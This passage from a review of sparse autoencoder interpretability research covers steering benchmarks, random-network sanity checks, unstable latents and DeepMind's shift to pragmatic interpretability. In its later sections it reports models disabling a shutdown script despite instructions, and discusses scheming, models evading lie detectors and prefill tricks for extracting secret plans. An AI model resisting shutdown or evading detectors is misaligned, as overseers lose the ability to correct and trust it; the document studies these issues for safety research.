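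To find more latents like the one for "hair", they multiply a latent's dictionary direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into word predictions. This gives a list of 20 tokens that the latent should promote. They then amplify the latent on a neutral prompt, "In my experience," and measure how far the best of those tokens rises in rank and probability. Computing this measure, called the output score, takes one pass through the model and no labelled data. The score was near zero for most latents in early layers and higher in late ones. Latents with a high output score rarely had a high input score, which measures whether the tokens that activate a latent are also tokens it promotes.

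When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1, the SAE scored 0.546 on AxBench at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, where it outperformed ReFT-r1. They report a two- to threefold improvement, which is correct relative to the figures Wu and colleagues published. But their own unfiltered SAE already scored 0.293 and 0.387, so about three quarters of the gain at layer 31 came from some other difference between the two teams' experiments. The filter also removes concepts from the SAE's test, because AxBench takes each concept from a latent. The rival methods' scores are still averages over all 500 concepts, including the ones removed for the SAE.

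### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the machine-written labels with human ones. They took posts from 11 forums on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their own posts. A question about Major League Baseball might carry the tags "baseball" and "mlb". For each post, they computed the share of tokens on which a latent was active, and counted the latent as predicting a tag if that share exceeded a threshold. They then scored every pairing of a latent with a tag:

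F1ᶜ = 2TP / (2TP + *w*·FP + FN)

TP is the number of posts that the latent flags correctly, FP the number it flags wrongly, and FN the number it misses. The weight is *w* = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π)), where π is the share of posts with the tag and π₀ is a constant that the researchers set to 0.001. For a tag that appears on 1 percent of posts, *w* is about 10, so one false alarm counts as much as ten misses. This weighting puts rare and common tags on the same scale. The low π₀ also favours high thresholds, so that a match depends on posts that keep returning to a topic. The researchers wanted this because users often leave out tags for things they mention only in passing.

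Next they discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs. They steered Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32, trying 20 strengths on 20 instructions for each pair. To limit overfitting, they tuned the pipeline on layer 32 and seven of the forums, holding out layer 17 and the other four forums.

On several forums the SAE scored about as well as the LoRA reference from AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen plot their averages instead of listing them, but the LoRA scores were 0.602 and 0.580, so the SAE's scores on those forums were roughly three to four times what Wu and colleagues reported for SAEs. Prompting still did better. Jørgensen and Hansen also tested 100 random latents with their original Neuronpedia labels and got low scores, largely in line with AxBench, so the negative result replicates. On a different model, Llama 3.1 8B, they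 could not get their method to steer well.

The LoRA comparison is weaker than it looks because Jørgensen and Hansen reused figures from Wu and colleagues, who had measured LoRA on other concepts and at other layers. Prompting scored clearly higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on Neuronpedia's labels, perhaps because a tag like "baseball" is easier to work into a reply than a machine-written description. LoRA might have scored higher on the tags too.

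Jørgensen and Hansen respond to the suspicion that the results are due entirely to easier labels. On the concept rating alone, the gap between steering and prompting mostly closed. Easier concepts should help both methods, so a smaller gap suggests that the new labels describe the latents' effects more accurately. This inference is reasonable as long as prompting wasn't already close to the maximum rating.

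The judge's mistakes add some noise to the scores. When the model, steered with a latent labelled "ornithology", described Walt Disney as a mousey-looking bird who grew up among finches, the judge gave it 0 for the concept. It also gave 0 for "Spain" when the model wrote a code comment in Spanish. In a small trial, Danish students rated some replies more generously than the judge did, but the trial found no clear bias towards one steering method.

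### The dictionary or its labels

AxBench's low scores could mean that the dictionary lacks good directions, or that it has them under the wrong labels. The new results suggest that the labels were a large part of the problem, but not all of it. Jørgensen and Hansen also compared the latents that their pipeline had selected with random latents, using the old Neuronpedia labels for both. The selected latents steered better. New labels can't explain the difference, so some latents must be better for steering than others, or at least have better original labels.

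Wu and colleagues therefore tested typical latents with machine-written labels, which is what someone would get by looking up a concept on Neuronpedia and amplifying the latent listed there. Their measurement still stands, but it does not show the best the dictionary could do. Jørgensen and Hansen come closer to measuring that, but they used at most 550 pairs per layer (50 from each of 11 forums), from a dictionary of about 131,000 latents. We can infer little about the other latents from their success. A cleaner test would relabel all of AxBench's original latents and rerun the benchmark without dropping any.

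Choosing latents with labelled texts worked for Jørgensen and Hansen but not for Wu and colleagues. One likely reason is that Wu and colleagues had to find a latent for every concept on their list, while the Stack Exchange pipeline could ignore any tag for which the dictionary had no good match. Even testing the best single latent may understate what a dictionary contains, since an SAE can split one concept among several latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that taking only the latents with the highest statistical scores was suboptimal, and that latents pointing in similar directions to a probe for the target behaviour tended to steer about equally well.

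The output score contributed less than Jørgensen and Hansen expected. Without it, their pipeline chooses latents only by what they detect, and those latents still steered fairly well. Arad and colleagues' filter had also added little at layer 31 compared with their own unfiltered run. At least in late layers, latents that detect a concept may also steer the model toward it more often than the example of "primary" suggests.

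The supervised pipeline gives up part of the original promise of SAEs, because it can only name a latent after something that people have already tagged, such as baseball. It can't find an aim that nobody had suspected. Anyone with thousands of tagged posts could also skip the SAE and compute a difference of means for baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't compare the two methods on their own data, so we don't know how much the SAE adds beyond what the tags provide. The output score needs no labelled examples, but it helps only with concepts that show up in the words a latent promotes.

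They don't recommend steering for products. They call it "controlled damage" and consider it useful for checking whether a label is right. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) study the capability loss caused by steering, and they likewise consider steering's practical effectiveness poorly understood. Such side effects matter even in research, for instance when someone steers a model to keep it from detecting that it is being tested.

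Jørgensen and Hansen go too far, however, in suggesting that successful steering would confirm a latent's "ground truth" label. Success shows that pushing in the latent's direction, at a strength chosen to give the best score, can produce the concept. It doesn't show that the model normally uses the direction that way. Failed steering isn't conclusive either, because the latent for "primary" plainly detects that word even though turning it up produces "school".

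### Whether interpretability scores predict steering

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (ICLR 2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues tested whether SAEs with higher automated interpretability scores are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs, using five designs at six levels of sparsity on each of three models, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B. For each SAE, they used a language model to score the descriptions of 1,000 latents, then sampled 100 latents and steered with them under the AxBench protocol.

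They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which measures how consistently the SAE with the higher interpretability score in each pair also steers better. A value of 1 means the rankings agree on every pair, and 0 means they agree no more often than chance. Over 4,005 pairs, τ was 0.298, with a 95 percent interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65 percent of pairs, so the association is real but a poor basis for choosing an SAE.

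To find the latents that steer best, Wang and colleagues then measured how much turning up each latent changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token, and kept those with large changes. On Gemma 2 9B, this raised the average steering score from 0.142 to 0.289, compared with 0.255 for latents chosen by output score. Among the selected latents, the correlation τ fell to 0.082, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The researchers write in their summary that the correlation can become negative, but none of the negative values was statistically significant. They also tried several subsets of latents for each SAE and kept whichever steered best, so luck may account for some of the improvement.

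Part of the original correlation may come from the machine-written descriptions of the latents. The steering test measures whether the model expresses the described concept, so a bad description lowers both scores. The study also compares only the average scores of whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether latents with accurate descriptions steer better than others in the same SAE. That comparison would be more useful to a researcher deciding whether to trust a particular latent.

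The association was strongest in the sparsest SAEs. τ was 0.54 with about 50 latents active per token and −0.22 with about 520, though each figure rests on only 15 SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen thought this might explain AxBench's poor result, because Neuronpedia's labels were for SAEs that were less sparse than others in the same release. They ran their pipeline on both kinds, including SAEs with only 10 or 11 active latents, and found that high sparsity made little difference to steering. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding, though Jørgensen and Hansen present it as a contradiction. Interpretability scores could predict steering better among sparse SAEs even if sparse SAEs steer no better on average. Their comparison does make it unlikely that AxBench's SAEs did badly just because they weren't sparse enough.

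## Sparse autoencoders trained on random networks, and dictionaries that disagree

The probing and steering tests all used trained models, so they could not show what an SAE finds in an untrained one. Researchers can check this by training SAEs on a network with random weights, which serves as a null model (a system known to lack the structure in question). They can also train two SAEs on the same activations and see whether the dictionaries match. Neither check requires a list of the model's true features.

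### A precedent from image classifiers

The null-model check is older than SAEs. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier's decision, and researchers often judged them by eye. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the maps. Maps from two methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, hardly changed even when no trained weights remained. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using a trained model. Such maps can't explain what a classifier has learned. Plain gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed the test.

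Judging the maps by eye would have missed some of the change. With a method called integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, even though the correlation between the signed values of the old and new maps had dropped to zero almost as soon as randomization began.

The check's results can also depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the check should rule out confounding factors, and presents custom tasks on which Guided BackProp did as well as plain gradients.

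### Untrained language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the check to SAEs trained on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and randomised copies of them. Some copies had the weights from before training began, and others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a control, the researchers also fed a trained model new random numbers each time a token appeared, in place of the token, so that no word had a consistent representation and no description of a latent could fit.

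A language model described 100 latents from each SAE. A judge then saw passages with certain tokens marked and had to decide, from the description alone, whether the marked tokens activated the latent. On the largest Pythia model, the scores for trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Reconstruction measures were often similar too. On the smallest model, the randomised versions scored relatively low, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. The gap between trained and randomised versions narrowed as the models grew, so the score was least informative for the largest models, which are closest to those people use.

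A little algebra shows how this could happen. Suppose the numbers that represent the input text are already a sparse sum of directions, **x** = *D***z**. A layer that multiplies them by a random matrix *W* produces

*W***x** = (*WD*)**z**

The dictionary has changed from *D* to *WD*, but the sparse activities **z** are the same, so an SAE can recover them even though *W* is untrained. Heap and colleagues found some support for this explanation in toy experiments. They also found signs that random layers make their inputs sparser, but left open which effect matters more in transformers.

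A random transformer's activations still depend on the input word, so it is not an empty null model. If a latent is active only on the word "dog", then "the word dog" is a correct description of it and should score highly. But that score is not evidence that the model has learned something.

The SAEs did differ in how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread grew in later layers of trained models but tended to stay low in randomised models, because latents there responded to one or a few tokens. Spread alone can't identify abstract concepts, though, since it was also high in the control, where the latents had nothing meaningful to respond to.

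Heap and colleagues first released the study in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, but their revised version makes a narrower claim than that title suggests. They accept that some features from trained models clearly reflect learned computation, and they state explicitly that their results don't rule out SAEs finding more in trained models than in random ones. They also cite chess experiments in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models. They criticize the average score because it can't show whether a given SAE has found anything the model learned in training.

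### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also tests the usual scores in two ways. The first test used 100-dimensional artificial activations generated from 3,200 known feature directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. The researchers gave every SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK, a design that keeps only the *k* most active latents on each input, recovered 99.9 percent of them. Three other designs explained about two thirds of the variance in the activations but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK, for example, recovered three of the 3,200.

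The researchers then made some features much more common than others, as in real models, with frequencies from about one input in 16 to one in 300,000. All four designs explained 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them common ones.

The low figures are less damning than they sound because, with these frequencies, the most common 9 percent of features account for roughly 59 percent of the occasions on which any feature is active, and an SAE trained to reconstruct activations should learn those first. But the features that matter most for safety may be rare. The result also counts against reconstruction as a test, because an SAE that had found 43 percent of the features explained the same share of the variance as one that had found 7 percent.

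In the second test, the language models were real and trained, but parts of the SAEs were random. One version had a decoder fixed at random directions, and another had a fixed random encoder. In a "soft-frozen" version, training could adjust each decoder direction as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. The results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B were:

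| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fixed random decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Sparse probing here measures how well the single best latent identifies a concept. Causal editing transfers latent values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit changes the model's output for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its output for the language spoken there as French. On automated interpretability, where guessing scores 0.5, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

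The researchers' conclusion that the partly random SAEs match fully trained ones is too strong, because no single baseline did so on every measure. The fixed decoder came closest on probing but did badly on causal editing. The soft-frozen decoder was closest on causal editing but poor on probing. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better on probing in 21 of 30 comparisons across two models, and on causal editing in 20.

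The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name implies. Each direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which lets it turn by up to 37 degrees. That is enough to give it a cosine of 0.6 with a direction that was at right angles to its starting point, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training can therefore still turn latents a good part of the way towards real features. Learned directions evidently contribute to the causal editing score, which fell from 0.728 to 0.681 when the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, a turn of 18 degrees, and was about 0.56 with a fixed decoder.

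Sparse probing appears to be a weaker test of SAEs than causal editing, because random directions score almost as well on it as learned ones. The researchers suspect that with tens of thousands of latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. They present the work as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs, which is about as much as the results support.

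### How sparsity can favour a misleading dictionary

An SAE can also go wrong while meeting its training objective perfectly. Suppose a model stores "animal" as the direction (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) when the animal is a dog. Every token in the data refers to an animal, and half of them refer to dogs. A cat then produces the activations (1, 0) and a dog produces (1, 1). Two dictionaries can reconstruct these activations without any error:

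| Input | Latents active with {(1, 0), (0, 1)} | Latents active with {(1, 0), (1, 1)} |
|---|---|---|
| Other animal, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Dog, (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The left-hand dictionary matches how the model stores the two concepts, but training favours the right-hand one because it is sparser. Its first latent seems to represent "animal" but is inactive on dogs, which make up half of the data. The "mammal, except pigs" latent described earlier has a similar gap. Researchers call this feature absorption, because the "dog" latent has absorbed the part of "animal" that applies to dogs.

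The misleading dictionary also has the lower penalty under the standard penalty, which is on total activity rather than the number of active latents. With directions held to length 1, the direction (1, 1) becomes (0.71, 0.71), and its latent needs an activity of 1.41 to reconstruct a dog. When cats and dogs are equally common, the average penalty is 1.5λ for the accurate dictionary and 1.21λ for the misleading one. If a fraction *p* of the tokens are dogs, the penalties are (1 + *p*)λ and (1 + 0.41*p*)λ, so the misleading dictionary has the lower penalty however rare dogs are. An encoder can easily produce the activities this dictionary needs. For the first latent, it subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which gives 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog.

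Absorption can make interventions misleading, as well as labels. Ablating the supposed "animal" latent would change nothing when the model processes text about dogs, and a researcher might conclude that the model doesn't represent dogs as animals. A linear probe could avoid the problem by reading the first coordinate directly.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe a case of absorption from real models, in which a latent for words that start with L may be inactive on "lion" because "lion" has its own latent. More training data probably won't reduce absorption. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens often had less absorption than those trained on 500 million. This is consistent with absorption being caused by the training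 objective rather than a shortage of examples.

### Larger dictionaries

The same pressure towards sparsity can change which latents an SAE learns when researchers enlarge its dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine, one for each combination, and use only one for a blue square. It is sparser, but it has no separate latent for "blue".

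Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs find *canonical* units, meaning a set of latents that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. They compared SAEs with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents on GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it got worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information and adding the latent duplicated it, so they replaced the similar old latents with the new one.

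They found latents of both kinds. Lin and Liu estimated that about a third of the larger SAE's latents were absent from the smaller one. Some of the rest were narrower versions of a single latent in the smaller SAE. Bricken and colleagues had already seen this kind of splitting when a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, became separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Others resembled several of the smaller SAE's latents at once, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square".

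Leask and colleagues broke such latents down by training a second SAE on the dictionary directions of the first. It split a latent for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. The split shows that the latent's direction is close to a sum of other meaningful directions. It is weaker evidence that the model itself forms its representation of Einstein from those parts, because the second SAE's training favors sparsity, as the first's did.

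They suggest trying several sizes and using whichever suits the task. That is sensible for practical work, but a claim that a model has a feature for Einstein, if it rests on an SAE latent, may hold at one dictionary size and fail at another.

### Different random seeds

Dictionaries of the same size can disagree too. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They then matched each latent in one SAE to a unique partner in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible. They did this once using encoder weights and once using decoder weights, and counted a latent as shared if both gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on Pythia-160M shared 42 percent of their latents, and two with 131,000 each on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent.

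Latents without a counterpart had lower interpretability scores on average, but some scored well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The latent paired with it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, often in foreign text. A researcher who had trained only the second SAE might never have learned that an SAE could produce the citation latent.

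*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier reported that its training runs were robust to the random seed, based on a comparison of two seeds. Paulo and Belrose note that such earlier studies used smaller dictionaries and the older ReLU design, which they found to be more consistent across seeds than TopK.

SAEs can get similar scores on standard metrics and still have few matching latents. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma 2 2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens came close to the reference on reconstruction and sparse probing, but only 2 percent of its latents strictly matched the reference's. At 50 million tokens, 29 percent did. They also prove that two such SAEs will converge on the same latents as data grows, but the proof assumes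 that the objective has essentially one best dictionary and that training finds it. The results from different seeds cast doubt on that assumption for current SAEs.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations and checked how often each latent in one SAE had a close match in the other 95. About 52 percent of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 percent of the runs, and about 10 percent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 percent. Removing unstable latents damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their being active less often. Unstable latents also tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words.

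More training did not eliminate them, and their share levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. Switching to the older ReLU design cut the share to 0.3 percent but also reduced the variance the SAE explained from 89 to 83 percent.

The unstable latents rarely matched one by one, but as a group they occupied much the same *subspace*, the region spanned by a set of directions, as a plane is spanned by two. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a given latent in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Many different sets of directions can cover a plane, and SAEs with different seeds learned different sets. The SAEs may therefore be finding the same region but dividing it up differently.

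The evidence from GPT-2 is less clear-cut than the artificial example. By the researchers' measure, the unstable latents spanned about 60 percent as many dimensions as the activations have, far more than a plane. Even a random subspace of that size would contain about 60 percent of a typical vector's squared length, so some overlap between seeds is inevitable. Still, the subspace from one seed described the unstable latents of other seeds nearly as well as its own, which is more than chance would produce. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

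*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result to argue that an explanation can be stable at one level and unstable at the level below. It makes the same argument about circuits, whose algorithms can persist while the components change. For SAEs, this would mean making claims about subspaces instead of single latents. Such claims would be easier to reproduce but vaguer, because researchers usually label, steer and ablate one latent at a time.

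The stability of latents across training seeds distinguished trained networks from random ones, which Heap and colleagues' scores had failed to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although automated interpretability scores could still be high. If the result holds for larger models, retraining SAEs with new seeds is a useful check on whether their latents reflect anything a model has learned.

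Agreement between SAEs trained with different seeds can't show that their latents have the right labels. In the example of animals and dogs, the misleading dictionary has the lower loss whatever the seed, so a hundred SAEs could all learn it and agree perfectly, and all their "animal" latents would be inactive on dogs.

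## How laboratories changed their priorities

Laboratories had to decide how much work to put into SAEs before anyone could say what the latents represented. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced, alongside its probing results, that it was cutting back its fundamental research on SAEs. In December, it announced that it had given up the complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as its main goal and adopted what it calls a pragmatic approach. Both decisions reflect the view that researchers should judge explanations by what they let people do, since nobody can check directly whether they are true. Researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere have argued against that view, and other laboratories made different choices.

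### The March decision

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders (SAEs) partly in the hope that their latents would capture a single correct set of concepts inside a model. By March 2025, Smith and colleagues thought current SAEs were clearly far from doing so, and they weren't sure that such a set exists. They argued that interpretability could do without one. For example, a rough account of a model's computation might be enough to find out whether the model is only pretending to share its developers' aims. But a rough account isn't exactly true, so it has to be tested some other way. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs would one day help with such ambitious problems, they should already make something new possible.

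The team would not have changed its plans just because sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did worse than a linear probe, but other groups had reported failures too. The few successes with a clear baseline mostly involved simple concepts, such as whether a text is a regular expression (a pattern for searching text). The team gave little weight to any single failure, because nobody knew which tasks suited SAEs best. But it thought that if SAEs were a big step forward, tasks where they beat the baselines should have been easier to find.

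This is a sensible way to combine weak evidence, but it depends on the individual results. One of them was the low AxBench steering score, which later work traced partly to bad labels.

The team wrote that it did not consider SAEs useless and was not telling everyone to stop working on them. It speculated that the field was "somewhat over invested" in them, planned to keep using them to investigate puzzling model behaviour, and said it might return to the research if someone made progress on their main faults. It said it could not easily tell whether a fault was fundamental or fixable, but it was encouraged by Matryoshka SAEs, a modest change to the training loss that seemed to reduce feature absorption.

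The team continued to release SAEs. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, from December 2025, repeats that fundamental SAE research is no longer a priority and offers the new SAEs as a tool for other researchers. The *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper* describes SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

### Proxy tasks and the simplest method

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the December statement, extends the argument from SAEs to interpretability as a whole. The team wants the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) to go well. It recommends that researchers name an intermediate goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested. Since nobody can study future models yet, it suggests they then pick a proxy task that they can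 measure on today's models. Success on a good proxy task would make them believe they had got closer to the goal.

The team drew this lesson from its own work in 2024. It had spent months designing SAEs with lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity. The error fell, but the team couldn't say what the improvement meant. Although a perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, nobody knew how low the error had to be for an imperfect SAE to be useful, or what a slightly lower error made possible. Larger SAEs also found new concepts in the remaining error, so it wasn't just noise.

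Automated interpretability scores had a similar weakness. Smith and colleagues pointed out that the usual average, taken over randomly chosen latents, weights them equally regardless of how often each is active. An SAE can therefore score well even if its most frequently active latents are uninterpretable.

The team judged that it learned more from proxy tasks because they could prove it wrong, as the probing experiment had. Nanda (2025) summarised the results in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the statement came out. SAEs were good at suggesting explanations that researchers hadn't thought of, but they performed worse than probes and steering vectors when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

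The team also recommends starting with the simplest method, which may not involve a model's internals. Its example is an experiment in which a model solving maths problems learns that it will be shut down before it finishes, and sometimes disables the shutdown script. Some models did this even when asked to allow the shutdown. The team read Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and concluded that the model was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, Gemini always complied. They stopped there, without using the more demanding methods that examine the model's internals.

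The experiment is good evidence against a determined wish to survive, but weaker evidence about why Gemini resisted in the first place. A model that weakly preferred to stay on, but more strongly preferred to obey explicit orders, would also have complied once the order was clear. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still resisted occasionally under the clearer prompt. DeepMind's team guessed that models trained for coding might treat the script as a puzzle, but couldn't investigate because it had no access to the Codex models' internals.

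### The case against judging by usefulness

An interpretability method usually takes more effort than prompting. Researchers may have to train an SAE, label its latents and work out which ones matter. If they judge methods only by their scores on tasks that prompting can also do, many will score worse than prompting. Researchers will then drop those methods, whether or not they had revealed anything true, and keep the ones that suit today's models.

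DeepMind favours simple methods, such as forcing a model to begin its answer with words like "My secret plan is" and seeing how it continues. The team reports that this kind of trick was the best available for extracting secret knowledge. A commenter on the statement replied that it works because current models don't check for it, and that smarter models will. The commenter suggested teaching a model about the trick and running the comparison again, which would be a fairer test of whether methods that read activations are worth the effort.

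A team can also succeed at a task without understanding why. DeepMind praises Anthropic's steering work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for succeeding with a highly incomplete understanding of the model. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, sees this as a danger and compares it to fixing a program by changing settings until the fault goes away. The repair may hold, but nobody can predict when it will stop working. He expects AGI to look very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that will still apply to it. He also thinks that a model's outward behaviour often fits more than one explanation, especially if the model is scheming (secretly working against its developers). The shutdown experiment has this problem, since a confused model and a mildly self-interested one would both have complied.

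Another risk is overfitting. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports DeepMind's approach, warns that the harder researchers optimise a proxy, the more likely it is to drift from the goal it stands for. DeepMind's team had already raised this problem, using the example of a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now". Such a detector would score perfectly on a badly chosen benchmark but miss a model that lies strategically. The risk is greater if developers train a model against a detector, because the model may learn to evade it.

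Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from early 2026, describes a case where a probe still worked after being used in training. The company used a probe for hallucinations (false statements a model makes up) to reward a model during training, but ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model. Hallucinations fell, and the probe could still detect them in the trained model after billions of tokens of training. The result covers only one behaviour and comes from a company that sells the approach, and the model had no evident goal that hallucinating would serve.

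Some critics reject usefulness as the standard. In *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), David Bau, who runs an academic interpretability laboratory, compares pragmatic interpretability to spectacle-making in Venice around 1600. The craft was very useful, but the discoveries came when Galileo pointed lenses at the sky, although the Venetian senate wanted them for spotting ships. Bau thinks AI gives researchers a first chance to study what thinking is in something other than an animal, and that they should do so even without a practical reason. A reader objected that Galileo wasn't looking idly, since he already wanted to know whether Copernicus was right. Bau agreed and changed the text. The corrected story is fairly close to DeepMind's advice that researchers may follow their curiosity but should work toward a test. Bau and DeepMind still disagree about deadlines, because DeepMind's team aims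 for signs of progress within two weeks, which an astronomer in 1609 probably could not have promised.

Gao proposes replacing a model's activations with ones predicted from written explanations, then checking whether the model performs as well as before. He also wants to test whether circuits are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour they are meant to explain. But he acknowledges that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest versions of such tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He compares this to research on AI capabilities, which advanced quickly with imperfect measures. The comparison only partly works, because solving more maths problems is useful in itself, while a circuit that passes a weak test may be useless. DeepMind's complaint that nobody knew what a middling reconstruction error score meant also applies to some of Gao's measures.

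A commenter on Gao's essay doubted that the goal makes sense. The commenter argued that to answer any question about a model with certainty, a person would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in it, and no human can keep that much detail in mind. If Gao would accept answers that are better supported but not certain, the commenter saw little reason to call the programme ambitious rather than pragmatic.

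### Tasks that test understanding

DeepMind's main reply is that a proxy task can test understanding. Researchers who think they have explained something should be able to predict what will happen when they change it. For instance, if a single direction in the activations controls whether a model refuses requests, removing that direction should make the model answer harmful requests, and the team had found that it does. Another proxy task is to give a model a hidden goal and see whether researchers who don't know the goal can find it.

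A project the team supervised shows how this can work without any obvious safety application. The researchers compared a reasoning model, which is trained to think at length before it answers, with the base model it was made from. The two models' predictions differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those where the reasoning model wrote "Wait" and reconsidered. When the researchers supplied the "Wait", the base model could reconsider fairly well. They concluded that training had taught the model *when* to reconsider more than *how*. To test this, they let the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to signal when to go back. At each signal, a steering vector pushed the base model to reconsider. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

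Occasional signals about timing helped the base model a lot, which should not have happened if the reasoning model had learned entirely new skills. This is a much better test of an explanation than whether a sparse autoencoder beats a probe at classification. The team wants such tests to avoid terms that only interpretability researchers use. It prefers evidence that a steering vector increases blackmail to evidence that a latent "is causally meaningful", since outsiders can check the first without accepting any theory of latents.

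A successful prediction is not enough to support a claim if researchers searched for whatever would make it succeed. The team discusses this problem in relation to SAE latents that seem to track whether a model knows facts about a person or thing. Steering with these latents made the model invent answers instead of admitting ignorance, or claim ignorance about easy questions. It is easy to find some vector that disrupts a model's "I don't know", but the team found this result convincing because the search that turned up the latents did not involve refusals to answer. Keeping the search separate from the task used to test its results is a useful rule for proxy tasks in general, and benchmarks on which researchers tune their methods don't satisfy it.

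The reply answers the charge that proxy tasks ignore understanding, at least when the tasks are well chosen. It doesn't fully answer Gao, because several explanations may correctly predict the result of one experiment but differ in other cases. The selection problem also remains whenever a team ranks methods by their scores. The team partly accepts this, since it requires projects that offer a new method to compare it with baselines, but it mostly requires only non-trivial predictions from projects that offer an explanation.

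Others have tried to combine the two aims. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. An encoder compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and a decoder answers questions about the model using only this list. The assistant can't predict well unless the list carries relevant information, and people can read the list. However, accurate predictions would not guarantee that people reading the list understand each concept correctly, a problem SAE labels already have. *Automated interpretability driven model auditing and control* proposes judging explanations by whether experts can use them to spot a model's errors and whether automated tools can then fix those errors. This is a demanding test of usefulness, but as with steering, a successful repair doesn't show that the model normally works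 the way the explanation claims.
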